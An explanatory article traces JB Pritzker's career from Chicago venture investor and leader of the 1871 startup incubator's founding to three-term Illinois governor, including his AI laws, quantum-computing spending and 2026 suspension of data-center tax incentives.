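# JB Pritzker: From Technology Investor and 1871 Founder to Governor of Illinois

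## How did Pritzker become a technology investor and the founder of 1871?

JB Pritzker, a Democrat, has been governor of Illinois since January 2019 and won a third term on 3 November 2026. Before politics became his full-time work, he spent about two decades as an investor in Chicago and led the effort to open 1871, a nonprofit center for technology startups in the city.

### Family money and education

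The fortune behind Pritzker's career came from hotels and manufacturing. His uncle Jay bought a Los Angeles hotel, the Hyatt House, in 1957 and brought in his younger brother Donald, JB's father, to run it. By 1972, Hyatt was the fifth-largest hotel chain in the United States. The family also owned Marmon, a conglomerate of mostly manufacturing companies. When Jay died in 1999, the hotels and industrial businesses together were worth about $15 billion, according to a 2014 profile in Chicago magazine.

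Pritzker grew up in Atherton, California, in what became Silicon Valley. He went to Milton Academy, a boarding school in Massachusetts, spent a year at Georgetown University and then transferred to Duke University, where he earned a degree in political science in 1987. After working as a congressional aide in Washington, he studied law at Northwestern University and graduated in 1993. He had chosen not to study business and expected to go into politics.

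Pritzker's first job after law school was at the Chicago Corporation, a small investment bank, where he began to meet people who were starting internet companies. By late 1995, he told the magazine, he had seen several of these companies that he thought were "tremendous opportunities" but that needed too little money to interest an investment bank. He set up his own firm, New World Ventures, to make the investments himself.

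### New World Ventures and the Pritzker Group

New World Ventures was a venture capital firm that bought stakes in young, risky companies, hoping a few would grow fast enough to cover the losses on those that failed. Chicago Innovation's *J.B. Pritzker*, a profile by an awards organization, dates the founding to 1995, while Chicago Booth's *The one question Tony and J.B. Pritzker ask before they invest* (2017) gives 1996. But the 1996 date is for the Pritzker Group, which JB ran with his brother Anthony, and the brothers did not form that partnership until several years later. Late 1995 is therefore the better date for New World Ventures, and it fits Pritzker's own recollection.

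The partnership grew out of a family dispute. In 2000 seven members of the fourth generation, including JB and Anthony, accused the three relatives in charge of diverting assets to themselves, and two younger cousins later sued over their trust funds. The family agreed to break up its holdings, sell businesses or take them public, and divide the proceeds. Almost immediately after the settlement, JB and Anthony met at JB's house in Lake Geneva, Wisconsin, to plan their own firm.

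The Pritzker Group had three lines of business. New World Ventures became its venture-capital arm and later took the name Pritzker Group Venture Capital. A second arm handled private equity, which usually means buying a controlling stake in an established company, improving its performance and profiting from its higher value. The third managed investment portfolios for clients. JB looked for promising companies and made the deals, while Anthony ran operations.

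Pritzker inherited much of his capital. The break-up of the family fortune took about a decade and gave him, like most of his cousins, control of more than $1 billion. Forbes put his net worth at $3 billion in 2013, so the inheritance accounts for at least a third of that. Chicago magazine attributed the growth to judicious investments, including one in Facebook well before it went public. The other $2 billion or so is a poor measure of his skill, though, because $1 billion in ordinary shares would also have grown over those years.

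Several of the individual investments are on record:

- **Egreetings.com**, an online greeting-card company, was one of the early successes of New World Ventures. It went public in 1999, near the top of the first internet boom.
- **Gogo**, which provides internet service on aircraft, went public in 2013, years after Pritzker had invested. At the end of January 2014 the stock market valued the whole company at $1.7 billion. The size of his stake, and so of his gain, is not part of the published account.
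- **SMS Assist**, a Chicago company that helps large businesses outsource the upkeep of their buildings, received $62 million from the brothers around 2013. Pritzker argued at the time that Chicago had enough money for new companies but too little for those that had outgrown their first funding, and this was an attempt to supply it.

One company on the private-equity side made television wall brackets and was losing sales to foreign firms that undercut it on Amazon. According to Chicago Booth, the brothers responded by selling their own brackets there at a lower price under a different brand, and these became bestsellers.

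By 2014, only about 30 percent of the venture arm's funding had gone to Chicago companies. Pritzker's spokesman put that share at $300 million across 104 companies and said no other single venture firm had committed as much in the city. The percentage and the dollar amount imply total venture investment of around $1 billion.

Anthony Pritzker, a co-owner of the Pritzker Group, reported that the firm's investments returned 28.7% from 2007 to 2012, a period that included the 2008 financial crisis. The figure does not separate JB's deals from Anthony's, and its meaning depends on whether it is a yearly rate or a total. At 28.7% a year, money grows to about three and a half times its starting value in five years, while a total return of 28.7% is only about 5% a year.

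### How 1871 came about

Besides investing, Pritzker helped build organizations that technology industries tend to need. He was a founding director of the Chicagoland Entrepreneurial Center, a nonprofit that supports people starting companies, and a founding board member of the Illinois Venture Capital Association. In May 2011, he and three other business figures gave a total of $100,000 to Built In Chicago, an online community for the city's technology workers.

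Matt Moog, the founder of that community, also ran Viewpoints Network, in which New World Ventures had invested. Around mid-2011, Pritzker asked him to chair a project to open a physical space for startups. Announcing the project in Built In's *1871* (2012), Moog wrote that people in the city had long talked about such a place and that Pritzker "decided it was about time we did something about it." The name 1871 refers to the year of the Great Chicago Fire and to the rebuilding that followed.

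1871 was a startup incubator, an organization that gives young companies workspace, advice and contacts. Many incubators take a share of ownership in return, but 1871 charged its members fees instead. For that reason, The Next Web's *50,000 square foot center for Chicagoland startups set to launch* (2011) classed it as closer to a shared office than to an investor.

Pritzker put in $1 million and, by Moog's account, backed the lease. Governor Pat Quinn committed $2.3 million from a state public-works program, according to the State of Illinois's *Governor Quinn Announces First Start-Ups of New Digital Technology Center* (2012). Cisco, CDW and Comcast gave in-kind support, according to 1871's announcement that March.

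The promise on the lease may have mattered as much as the cash. A similar Chicago venture, the Syncubator, had earlier collapsed after its founder stopped paying the rent, and The Next Web credited Pritzker's wealth with making the new center stable.

The organizers looked at about 200 sites and chose the 12th floor of the Merchandise Mart, a vast commercial building on the Chicago River. They wanted to be in the business district, close to established companies that might become customers or partners. The 50,000-square-foot center opened on 2 May 2012, and the Chicagoland Entrepreneurial Center operated it.

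Membership cost $125 to $400 a month, according to Time Out's *1871, Chicago's new tech hub*. The lowest fee bought shared space on nights and weekends, and the highest bought a reserved place with a lockable cabinet and use of the conference rooms. Members could also attend workshops and meet volunteer experts one-on-one. A coding school and an accelerator, which puts startups through a short, intensive program, had space on the same floor. Kevin Willer, who ran the Chicagoland Entrepreneurial Center, counted 149 startups in residence by August. He also reported more than 30 workshops and over 170 sessions with experts in *100 Days of 1871* (2012).

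In 2014 the state also paid for a $2.5 million expansion. In 2015 the head of Novel Coworking, a competitor, objected to taxpayers subsidizing one shared office when startups could rent cheap space elsewhere. Howard Tullman, then chief executive of 1871, replied that ordinary shared offices did not offer the mentoring, workshops and events that 1871 did.

### Founder, or leader of the founders?

Many later accounts call Pritzker simply the founder, including Axios' *Chicago's office space woes continue* (2025) and the incubator's own release about the expansion (1871, 2014).

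People writing closer to the event shared the credit among more people, though not always the same ones. In September 2011 The Next Web named four founders, Pritzker, Moog, Willer and Troy Henikoff, who ran the accelerator. A year later, Willer listed the core team as Pritzker, Moog, Dan Lyne and Steven Collens. In its opening-day message, 1871 thanked more than a dozen people and firms, beginning with Collens and ending with Pritzker.

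Collens has a strong claim to having done the daily work of setting up 1871. He was a senior vice president at the Pritzker Group when he took on the job in 2011, and in WashU's *A new startup aims to help other health care startups*, he recalled working on it seven days a week. The mayor's office later credited him with having "spearheaded development and launch" of the incubator, according to Tom (2014) in *DailyWhale*.

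On this evidence, Pritzker led the group that founded 1871 and was its main private backer. The idea predated his involvement, other people planned and ran the center, and the state supplied more of the opening money than he did. But he decided to go ahead, recruited the chair, and took on financial risk before the state's grant was public. His firm also employed the man who did much of the work. The center plausibly would not have opened in 2012 without him.

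### What the job figures measure

In a February 2025 memo, Betsy Ziegler, the chief executive of 1871, credited the incubator with 15,000 jobs and $4 billion in venture capital raised. These are the organization's own totals for companies that passed through it, and they don't measure how many of the jobs would have existed anyway.

One difficulty in measuring 1871's effect on its startups is that a committee selected them. More than 300 startups applied before the opening for a space that could hold a little over 100. Collens explained in Doejo's *1871 aims to be Chicago’s phoenix of the digital community* that the committee chose them for their potential, momentum, progress and capacity to grow. Companies chosen this way were more likely than others to hire and raise money wherever they worked. A fair test would compare them with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place.

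The City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel and Governor Quinn Announce Successful First Year of 1871* (2013) states that the first-year totals of 800 jobs and nearly $30 million in capital came from a survey in which founders reported on their own companies. More than 40 percent of that capital was the entrepreneurs' own money, according to Techli's *1871 anniversary spotlights Chicago startup growth*.

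The later totals also rose quickly. By October 2025, eight months after Ziegler's memo, 1871 (2025) was reporting more than 18,700 jobs and $6.2 billion raised. The increase seems more likely to reflect an updated or wider count than eight months of growth among its former members.

Two estimates of citywide startup investment differ widely, and neither isolates 1871's effect. Dow Jones VentureSource, a research service, found that venture investment in Chicago-area startups fell from $732 million in 2011 to $448 million in 2013, the first full year after 1871 opened. Built In Chicago counted $1.1 billion for 2013, partly because it included money from individual investors and from Pritzker's own firm. Pritzker called the idea of a decline "laughable."

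### 1871 after the Merchandise Mart

The incubator grew to more than 115,000 square feet over two floors by April 2016, according to the City of Chicago (2016). That size became a burden when the pandemic emptied offices. 1871 paid for its space largely by renting parts of it to other organizations, and the number of these tenants fell from 52 to 15, according to Terrell (2025) in *Nonprofit's exit leaves vacant floor at Vornado's Merchandise Mart*. Rental income dropped by more than half. In 2022 the parent nonprofit's own rent was $3.1 million, about a third of its expenses.

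1871's lease ran to February 2030, but in February 2025 Ziegler announced that the organization would leave by 1 May and said that its $6 million in annual revenue should keep it stable without the rent. After some months of remote work, 1871 moved in October 2025 to an office that Edelman, a communications firm, provides next to its Chicago headquarters. It shares the space with a water-technology nonprofit and the Illinois Hispanic Chamber of Commerce. At the time of the move, 1871 reported about 500 startups and 60 corporate members.

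By the start of 2026, 1871 no longer had the large shared floor that Pritzker helped pay for. It was mainly a membership and events organization, offering mentoring and workshops online and in person.

### ChicagoNEXT and the move to politics

Pritzker's work on 1871 led to a semi-official role in the city. In October 2013 Mayor Rahm Emanuel launched ChicagoNEXT, a technology council within the city's economic development organization, to attract and support new companies, and made Pritzker its chair. Emanuel said he chose him because Pritzker had been promoting the idea of a Chicago technology industry before the city had much of one. As chair, Pritzker led the city's effort to attract startups while also being, by his spokesman's count, the largest venture investor in them.

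He had by then run for office once, losing a congressional primary in 1998. His uncle Jay had told him that he could achieve many of his policy goals by making money and staying out of public life, and he followed that advice for most of the next two decades. In April 2017 he announced he was running for governor. He still appeared with Anthony at a University of Chicago conference that May to discuss how they picked investments, but he stepped down as managing partner of the firm that year to campaign.

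## How did he rise from party donor to three-term governor?

Pritzker worked in Democratic politics before he worked in finance. He has credited his parents, who were active Democrats in California, with his interest in the party. In 1986, as a student at Duke, he volunteered for Terry Sanford's U.S. Senate campaign in North Carolina. After graduating, he moved to Washington and worked on trade and transportation as an aide to two Democrats, Representative Tom Lantos of California and Senator Alan Dixon of Illinois. In 1991, two years before he finished law school, he founded Democratic Leadership for the 21st Century, a national group that tried to attract voters under 40 to the party.

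### The 1998 race for Congress

For much of the 1990s, Pritzker wanted to represent Illinois's 9th congressional district, which covered Chicago's northern lakefront and the suburbs of Evanston and Skokie. Sidney Yates, a Democrat, had held the seat for decades. Pritzker set up a campaign committee in 1993 and prepared to run in 1994 and again in 1996, in case Yates retired. Yates ran both times, and Pritzker dropped his plans. His committee raised over $120,000 during these two attempts and spent most of it on running costs.

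Yates finally stepped down in 1998. The district was so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's primary was almost certain to succeed him. Pritzker, then 33, ran against two state legislators, Jan Schakowsky and Howard Carroll. He spent nearly $1 million of his own money, about half of it on television. The primary was then one of the most expensive congressional primaries in U.S. history. He came third with 20.5% of the vote, behind Schakowsky with 45.1% and Carroll with 34.4%.

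The three agreed on most issues, but Pritzker and Carroll ran as somewhat more moderate than Schakowsky and may have split the same voters. The two together took 54.9% of the vote. If the split decided the race, it probably kept Carroll from winning the seat, since he finished well ahead of Pritzker.

### Donor and party figure

After 1998 Pritzker took part in politics mainly as a donor. He also held one state post, as chair of the Illinois Human Rights Commission, which rules on discrimination complaints. Governor Rod Blagojevich, a Democrat, appointed him in 2003, and he served until 2006.

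In 2006 Pritzker hosted a fundraiser at his Chicago home for Hillary Clinton, who was running for re-election to the Senate. She made him a national co-chair of her 2008 presidential campaign, although her chief rival, Barack Obama, was a senator from Illinois. When she withdrew, he backed Obama and helped merge the two campaigns in the state. He had no official role in Clinton's 2016 campaign but was one of its largest donors. He gave more than $17.5 million to the campaign and its super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with the candidate.

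As governor, he also tried to influence who ran the state party. In 2021 he supported Chicago alderman Michelle Harris for party chair, but she lost to Representative Robin Kelly. A year later Kelly gave up her bid to stay on, and state legislator Elizabeth Hernandez, whom Pritzker supported, replaced her.

### The Blagojevich call

In 2008 the FBI was recording Blagojevich's phone calls as part of a corruption investigation. In one call, Blagojevich asked Pritzker whether he would like to be appointed state treasurer. Pritzker answered, "Yeah, that's the one I would want."

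The two men also discussed who should take the Senate seat that Obama was giving up to become president. Pritzker suggested Jesse White, the Illinois secretary of state. He said choosing White would "cover you on the African-American thing" and called him the "least offensive" Black candidate.

The Chicago Tribune released the recording during Pritzker's first campaign for governor. His opponents in the Democratic primary and the Republican governor, Bruce Rauner, criticized him. Pritzker said that he had done nothing wrong and had discussed the treasurer's job as a chance to do public service. He later apologized for some of his remarks. White accepted the apology and continued to support him.

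Law enforcement never accused Pritzker of wrongdoing. The recording shows that he was interested in high state office almost a decade before he ran for governor and was willing to discuss getting it by appointment.

### Three elections for governor

Pritzker has won three general elections, two of them against the same opponent.

| Year | Republican opponent | Pritzker | Opponent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
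| 2018 | Bruce Rauner | 54.53% | 38.83% | 15.7 points |
| 2022 | Darren Bailey | 54.91% | 42.37% | 12.5 points |
| 2026 | Darren Bailey | 60.79% | 35.81% | 25.0 points |

Pritzker entered the 2018 race for governor on 6 April 2017 and later chose Juliana Stratton, a first-term state representative, as his running mate. By December he had spent $42 million, all of it his own. Much of the party's organization also backed him, including the state AFL-CIO, 21 local unions and more than a dozen state legislators. In March 2018 he won the primary against five opponents with 45.13% of the vote.

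Pritzker spent $171.5 million of his own money on the whole campaign, mainly on television, digital outreach and staff, or about $69 for each vote he received in November. It is hard to say how much difference the money made, because a long budget crisis had already damaged Rauner. His approval rating had fallen to 36% in 2017, and many observers considered him the most vulnerable governor in the country. Rauner was also a wealthy former investor who could pay for his own campaign.

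In July 2021, Pritzker announced that he would run for reelection in 2022, a month after reports suggested that he might leave after one term. He put $35 million into his campaign fund in March 2021 and another $90 million in January 2022. His opponent was Darren Bailey, a farmer and state senator from southern Illinois who had become known for fighting Pritzker's pandemic mask orders.

Pritzker's share of the vote rose slightly from 2018 to 2022, but he received about 226,000 fewer votes and won by a smaller margin. Only about 51% of registered voters took part, according to Northern Public Radio's *State elections board certifies 2022 results* (2022). Susana Mendoza, the state comptroller, received more votes than anyone else on the Democratic ticket, including Pritzker.

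Illinois has no term limits for governors, and on 26 June 2025 Pritzker announced that he would seek a third term in 2026. His previous running mate, Stratton, was running for the U.S. Senate, so he chose Christian Mitchell, a former state representative who had been one of his deputy governors. Pritzker had no opponent in the March 2026 primary because the elections board had removed his only challenger from the ballot.

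Bailey won the Republican nomination with 53.3% of the vote against three rivals. He had lost a primary for Congress in 2024 (CBS News, *Illinois 2026 governor primary results set up rematch*, 2026), and Pearson (2026) called his second campaign for governor "poorly funded" in *Illinois governor race*.

Pritzker campaigned around the state on the cost of living and his opposition to President Trump (Szalinski, 2026, *Pritzker pledges to stay on ‘Team Fight’*). Data centers also became an issue after he suspended new state tax incentives for them. Bailey had tried to keep some distance from Trump, but Trump endorsed him in September. Pritzker's campaign linked Bailey to Trump and outspent him by millions of dollars (Kaufmann, 2026, *JB Pritzker wins historic third term as Illinois governor*).

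The Associated Press called the race minutes after the polls closed. By the count available in early December, Pritzker had 2,582,134 votes to Bailey's 1,520,909, while Collin Corbett, a former Republican strategist running as an independent, took 3.4%. Four counties that had voted for Bailey in 2022 switched to Pritzker, including Sangamon, home of the state capital, which had last chosen a Democrat for governor in 1964, and McHenry, northwest of Chicago, which had not done so since 1852.

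Pritzker won by 25.0 points, twice his margin against the same opponent four years earlier. Much of the gain probably came from a good year for Democrats, since Stratton won her Senate race on the same day by 25.7 points.

Pritzker is the first Democrat to win three terms as governor of Illinois. The last governor of either party to win a third term was Jim Thompson, a Republican, who did so in 1982 and won a fourth in 1986. Thompson served a record 14 years, Kaufmann noted. Pritzker will have served 12 if he completes this term in January 2031.

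### His record in office

Pritzker has governed as a progressive, with his party controlling both chambers of the legislature throughout. In 2019 he signed laws that raised the minimum wage in steps to $15 an hour, legalized recreational cannabis, protected abortion rights and started a $45 billion construction program funded partly by higher fuel taxes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he ordered businesses and schools to close. Later laws ended cash bail, banned the sale of assault weapons and set dates for closing coal and gas power plants. His largest defeat was over income tax. The Illinois constitution requires a single rate, but Pritzker wanted higher rates for higher incomes, with no increase for people making $250,000 or less. He said this would raise $3.4 billion, and he gave more than $55 million to the campaign for a constitutional amendment, which voters rejected in November 2020.

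### The dispute over his money

Supporters of self-funding usually argue that a politician who pays for his own campaign owes donors nothing. Critics answer that self-funding puts high office out of reach for people without a fortune, and that the candidate can use the same wealth to gain influence over the rest of the party.

Illinois normally limits how much a donor can give to a candidate. But when someone running for statewide office puts more than $250,000 of his own money into the race, the limits no longer apply to any candidate in it. The rule is meant to let opponents keep up. In practice, it helps opponents who know other very rich people, so a billionaire who funds his own campaign can make a rival's campaign more dependent on another billionaire.

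The 2020 tax vote was a contest of this kind, although no candidate was on the ballot. Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, gave more than $50 million to the opposition, almost as much as Pritzker gave in support. Griffin called the governor a hypocrite for promoting higher taxes on the rich while benefiting from offshore trusts and other ways of avoiding tax. Even if that criticism was fair, it had little bearing on whether the tax was a good idea.

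The question of independence came up again in the 2026 Senate primary. Pritzker had endorsed Stratton, who criticized her opponents for taking money from corporations. One of them, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, called this "very rich" from a candidate hoping for a super PAC to rescue her, Capitol News Illinois reported. By the end of June 2025, Stratton had raised about $1 million, while Krishnamoorthi had $22 million in his campaign fund. Pritzker's own political committee could help close the gap. Stratton won the primary with 40.4%. Her case illustrates the critics' second point, because a candidate can turn down corporate money more easily when a billionaire supports her.

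Pritzker's money has not always brought him victory. He lost in 1998 after spending heavily, and he lost the tax vote despite giving more than Griffin. His money probably gave him the clearest advantage in the 2018 primary, when he could advertise for almost a year without stopping to raise funds.

Pritzker's investments raise a separate problem, because his decisions as governor can change their value. In 2017, for example, he held shares in ExxonMobil, Chevron, Occidental Petroleum and ConocoPhillips. In 2021 he signed the law that will close the state's gas-fired power plants by 2045.

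When he became governor, Pritzker put his personal investments in a blind trust, in which an outside trustee buys and sells without consulting him. The trust does less to limit conflicts of interest at first, because he knows what went into it and can only guess what the trustee has sold. He also still knows that he belongs to the Hyatt family, and that a policy good for large investors in general is likely to be good for him.

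Forbes estimated his wealth at $3.6 billion when he took office in January 2019 and $3.9 billion in August 2025. He was then the second-richest elected official in the country, after Trump.

### A national committee and the 2028 question

In September 2026, two months before his own election, Pritzker started spending on races in other states through a new political action committee called Ready for the Fight. He was its honorary chair, according to the press release in Miller's *Pritzker launches $20 million PAC for national midterm push* (2026), but he also funded the committee and his political team ran it, as Moore (2026) reported in *‘Ready for the Fight’*.

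Pritzker's PAC planned to put at least $20 million into House races that it thought other Democrats had overlooked, many of them in districts Trump won in 2024. Its first targets included two Republicans, Representative Max Miller in Ohio and Brandon Herrera, a candidate in Texas, according to NOTUS's *Pritzker Jumps Into Midterms Money Battle With New $20M PAC*. It also supported two Democrats who won Senate seats, Scott Colom in Mississippi and Annie Andrews in South Carolina.

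Spending of this kind helps the party and earns goodwill for someone who may run for president. In 2024, Pritzker was among the possible running mates for Kamala Harris before she chose Tim Walz. By July 2026, he was appearing in presidential polls and building ties with Democratic parties in other states, Sfondeles (2026) wrote in *Pritzker for president?*. He said he was "not ruling" out a run in 2028, and people close to him said he had not decided. He had also looked into raising money from donors, which would be a change from how he paid for his campaigns for governor.

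During the fall, Pritzker avoided questions about a 2028 presidential run while doing several things that encouraged speculation about one. On a trip to Texas in September, he said he was focused on re-election, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Miller's *Pritzker joins Texas Democrats, deflects questions about 2028 presidential race* (2026). In October he planned a visit to South Carolina, which Szalinski and Moore (2026), in *Pritzker says ‘so much more to do’ in Illinois*, described as the first primary state.

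The morning after he won his third term, Pritzker thanked voters but was not ready to discuss 2028, according to CBS News' *Gov. Pritzker thanks supporters after winning third term* (2026). He had neither announced a presidential campaign nor ruled one out. The next president takes office in January 2029, halfway through the term he had just won. If Pritzker left early, Mitchell would become governor.

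## What has he done for the technology industry as governor, and where has he limited it?

Pritzker started by offering technology companies tax breaks and later added public money for quantum computing. In 2024 and 2025 he signed several laws, most of them initiated by legislators, that restrict particular uses of AI. His clearest change of direction was on data centers. He signed tax incentives for them in 2019, and in 2026 he suspended new incentives on his own authority.

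### The 2019 data-center incentives

The 2019 law, which had support from both parties, exempts qualifying data centers from state and local sales taxes on equipment for up to 20 years. Servers wear out or become outdated within a few years, so the savings recur as companies replace them. The state sales tax is 6.25%, so a company buying $100 million of servers saves $6.25 million before counting local taxes.

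To qualify, a center's operator and tenants must invest at least $250 million over five years and create at least 20 well-paid, full-time jobs. The center must also be carbon-neutral or meet a green building standard. Its contractors must sign project labor agreements, which set pay and working conditions with unions before construction starts. This requirement gave the building trades a direct interest in the program.

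Pritzker promoted the incentives. In October 2019, he called data centers "as critical a part of our infrastructure as our roads, trains and schools," according to the Daily Herald.

From 2020 to 2024, 27 data centers received incentives worth about $983 million, or about $36 million per center. The total is the estimated tax relief over the life of the agreements (Hytrek, 2026, *POWER Act data center regulation won’t move forward this spring*), so the state had not yet given up the whole amount.

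The state's commerce department estimated that each project creates 150 to 300 construction jobs, or 4,000 to 8,000 in all, according to Axios' *Illinois freezes data center tax incentives amid energy concerns* (2026). The tax relief works out at roughly $123,000 to $246,000 per construction job. This measure is crude because it leaves out the centers' permanent jobs and property taxes. But some of the centers would probably have come to Illinois without the incentives, which would raise the cost of each additional job. Axios also cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers report that credited the industry with $3.51 billion in direct and indirect tax revenue in Illinois in 2022–2023. That figure covers the whole industry, not just the centers that the incentives attracted.

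### Quantum computing

In 2024 Pritzker proposed $500 million in state funding for quantum computing, and the legislature approved it. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to attempt calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in a useful time, and they are still largely experimental. Much of the money was for the Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park, on the former U.S. Steel South Works site on Chicago's lakefront. The park was to have a shared cooling plant, because many quantum machines work only at temperatures near absolute zero.

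PsiQuantum, a California company, agreed in July 2024 to be the main tenant and promised about 150 jobs within five years. That December, IBM announced plans for a center to develop quantum software. Work on the site began in 2025.

Like the 1871 incubator, the plan used public money to bring young companies together in one place. But the quantum park is a much riskier investment. The promised jobs are few for the money, and the case for it depends on the technology working and on suppliers and other firms settling nearby.

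Some neighbors oppose the wider development, called Quantum Shore. In August 2026 they jeered Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson at a town hall for supporting it, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Data centers emerging as key issue in Illinois governor’s race* (2026).

### Laws on particular uses of AI

Pritzker signed at least six AI laws in 2024 and 2025. Each deals with one kind of harm, and none regulates the development of AI models in general.

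| Bill | What it does | Who enforces it | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 4762 (2024) | Voids some contract terms that let a company replace a performer's work with a digital copy | Courts, when someone disputes the contract | August 2024 |
| HB 4875 (2024) | Forbids unauthorized digital copies of a performer's voice or likeness | The performer, by suing | January 2025 |
| HB 4623 (2024) | Applies child pornography law to AI-generated images and videos | Prosecutors | January 2025 |
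| HB 3773 (2024) | Forbids AI use that results in discrimination in employment, and requires employers to disclose AI use | Department of Human Rights and Human Rights Commission | January 2026 |
| HB 1806 (2025) | Forbids using AI to provide therapy | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |
| HB 1859 (2025) | Stops community colleges from replacing human teachers with AI as the main instructors | College boards | January 2026 |

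The ideas for these bills came mainly from other officials. State representative Bob Morgan introduced the therapy bill after learning that some patients of online counseling services had been talking to chatbots without knowing it, according to Illinois Public Media's *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump’s order limiting AI regulation*. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. Attorney General Kwame Raoul initiated the child pornography bill. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor of the two bills on digital copies, said they ended up narrower than she had hoped. She wanted ordinary people to have the same protection as artists.

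The employment law probably affects the most people. Suppose 100 applicants under 40 and 100 over 40 apply for the same job, and a company's screening software passes 30 of the younger group but only 10 of the older. The software may have had no data on age but learned to favor recent graduates because most of the company's earlier hires were young.

Under HB 3773, the employer would have to tell applicants that it uses AI. A rejected older applicant could then file a charge with the Department of Human Rights, which would investigate. The case could go to the Human Rights Commission, which Pritzker once chaired. The employer could not defend itself merely by showing it had not meant to discriminate, because the law covers the results of using the software. It could still argue that the gap reflected real differences in qualifications.

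Rejected applicants can't easily tell whether older and younger people passed at different rates, because they learn that the company used AI but not how many people in each group passed.

### The turn against data-center incentives

AI made data centers larger and changed the politics around them. Data center applications to ComEd, northern Illinois's electric utility, used to average 150 to 200 megawatts. By 2026 they averaged 700 to 750 megawatts, its chief executive, Gil Quiniones, told Dougherty (2026), in *Gov. JB Pritzker suspends tax breaks for data centers, urges more discussion*. ComEd had nearly 100 requests totaling more than 30,000 megawatts, compared with a record customer demand of just under 24,000. Many of these projects may never be built, but even a fraction of them would need a lot of new power.

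Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills before they open. Northern Illinois belongs to PJM, a power grid covering all or part of 13 states, which holds auctions to secure enough power plants for future years. When expected demand rises faster than supply, the auction price rises for everyone. Actual and projected demand from data centers added $13 billion to the cost of two recent auctions across the grid. Quiniones said rising supply costs had added an average of $12 a month to household bills over four years.

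Lawmakers could not agree on how to address data centers in their fall 2025 session. They instead passed a broader energy law, the Clean and Reliable Grid Affordability Act, which Pritzker signed in January 2026. The law lifted a ban on large new nuclear plants and encouraged battery storage, according to the University of Illinois' *Data center growth in Illinois spurs debate over energy reliability and affordability*. The law also set air-pollution rules for data centers' backup generators, Capitol News Illinois reported.

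In his budget address on 18 February 2026, Pritzker proposed a two-year halt to new state tax incentives for data centers. He also urged PJM to make large users pay their fair share, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker to Halt Data Center Tax Perks as Power Bills Soar* (2026). The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that a halt would put Illinois at a disadvantage to neighboring states.

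### The POWER Act

The same month, Democratic legislators introduced the POWER Act (SB 4016 and HB 5513), a much broader bill that environmental groups had drawn up. Representative Robyn Gabel led it in the House and Senator Ram Villivalam in the Senate. Under the bill, data centers would have had to:

- supply and pay for their own electricity from renewable sources
- track and report their water use
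- sign agreements with the communities where they build, setting out what residents would get in return

Data centers could have connected to the grid faster if they met these standards. The Data Center Coalition also supported faster connections as a reward, but it wanted the clean-energy requirement to be voluntary. Its state policy director, Brad Tietz, argued that the bill unfairly singled out data centers when farming and manufacturing had similar effects on water and energy. He suggested that all large water users should report their use, according to Hytrek (2026) in *Lawmakers, stakeholders are ready for summer of data center negotiations*. His argument seems fair for water reporting but is weaker for electricity, where data centers account for much of the new demand.

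The bill had several hearings but never came to a vote before the session ended on 31 May. The interested groups had not started formal negotiations. Jen Walling of the Illinois Environmental Council partly blamed the calendar, since the House and Senate had met at the same time for only four weeks before May. Supporters also complained that Pritzker had made public statements but had engaged little with the legislature.

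Some lawmakers made a late attempt to pause the tax incentives without the rest of the bill. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch said the idea lacked support among House Democrats and "wasn't even close."

The industry tried and failed that spring to change the state's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that data centers can face lawsuits for storing such data even if another company collected it.

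### The suspension

On 5 June 2026, less than a week after the legislative session ended, Pritzker ordered the commerce department to stop processing new incentive agreements from 1 July. The legislature had declined to require this by law. The state would honor agreements signed before 1 July, so companies with pending applications had almost four weeks to finish them.

His announcement, published in full in Miller's *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements* (2026), also set out the legislation he wanted, much of which matched the POWER Act. He proposed a separate class of electricity rates for data centers, so that the costs they impose on the grid would not fall on households. Under his plan, centers that did not supply their own clean energy could temporarily lose power when the grid was under strain. He also wanted to ban the nondisclosure agreements that keep local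 governments from discussing projects with residents.

Pritzker warned that data centers could raise costs in Illinois by another $37 billion "in coming years." The estimate came from the Union of Concerned Scientists and covered 25 years, so it averages about $1.5 billion a year.

Environmental and consumer groups welcomed the announcement, but unions were angry. A headline quoted the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers as saying, "No governor is a king." In a joint statement, the union coalition Climate Jobs Illinois and the Illinois AFL-CIO called the pause "shortsighted." They argued that it would not lower bills, because developers would build in Indiana, Kentucky or Ohio and draw on the same electrical grid. They said Illinois would lose the union jobs and still pay higher prices.

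The unions were largely right about the immediate effect on bills. Ending a sales-tax exemption does not change electricity rates, and a data center elsewhere on the PJM grid can still push up auction prices in Illinois. But the pause stops the state from subsidizing additional demand, and a data center in another state does not use Illinois water. The pause also gave Pritzker some leverage, since companies and unions that wanted the incentives back had a reason to negotiate.

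In a radio interview quoted in *Pritzker touts some data center benefits* (Miller, 2026), Pritzker said the state had to "take a pause" until lawmakers dealt with water, power and noise. If they could, he saw construction jobs and lower property taxes for other residents as benefits of data centers.

### Hyperscale centers and the fall session

By late August Pritzker was taking a harder line on the largest data centers, which the industry calls hyperscale. "We're not going to do hyperscalers," he said at a campaign stop in McLean County, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker says state won't trade farmland for data centers* (2026). He added that Illinois had not pursued the massive campuses found in Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania.

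But companies were already planning them in Illinois. *The Illinois Legislature Chooses Data Centers Over You* (June 2026), from the environmental group Prairie Rivers Network, counted multiple hyperscale projects approved in the state that year, with a combined demand of more than 4,500 megawatts. Pritzker's suspension made new projects more expensive but did not forbid them, so his remark is better read as what he wanted than as state policy.

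In September he said the legislature would consider the POWER Act at its fall session, which met on 17–19 November and 1–3 December. Rather than wait for the state, Chicago mayor Johnson and several city council members proposed a 12-month ban on new data centers in the city, according to Miller (2026) in *Coverage roundup*. Talamonti (2026) reported in *Disagreement remains over data center legislation* that in mid-October Pritzker acknowledged disagreements over the state bill but still expected one to be ready.

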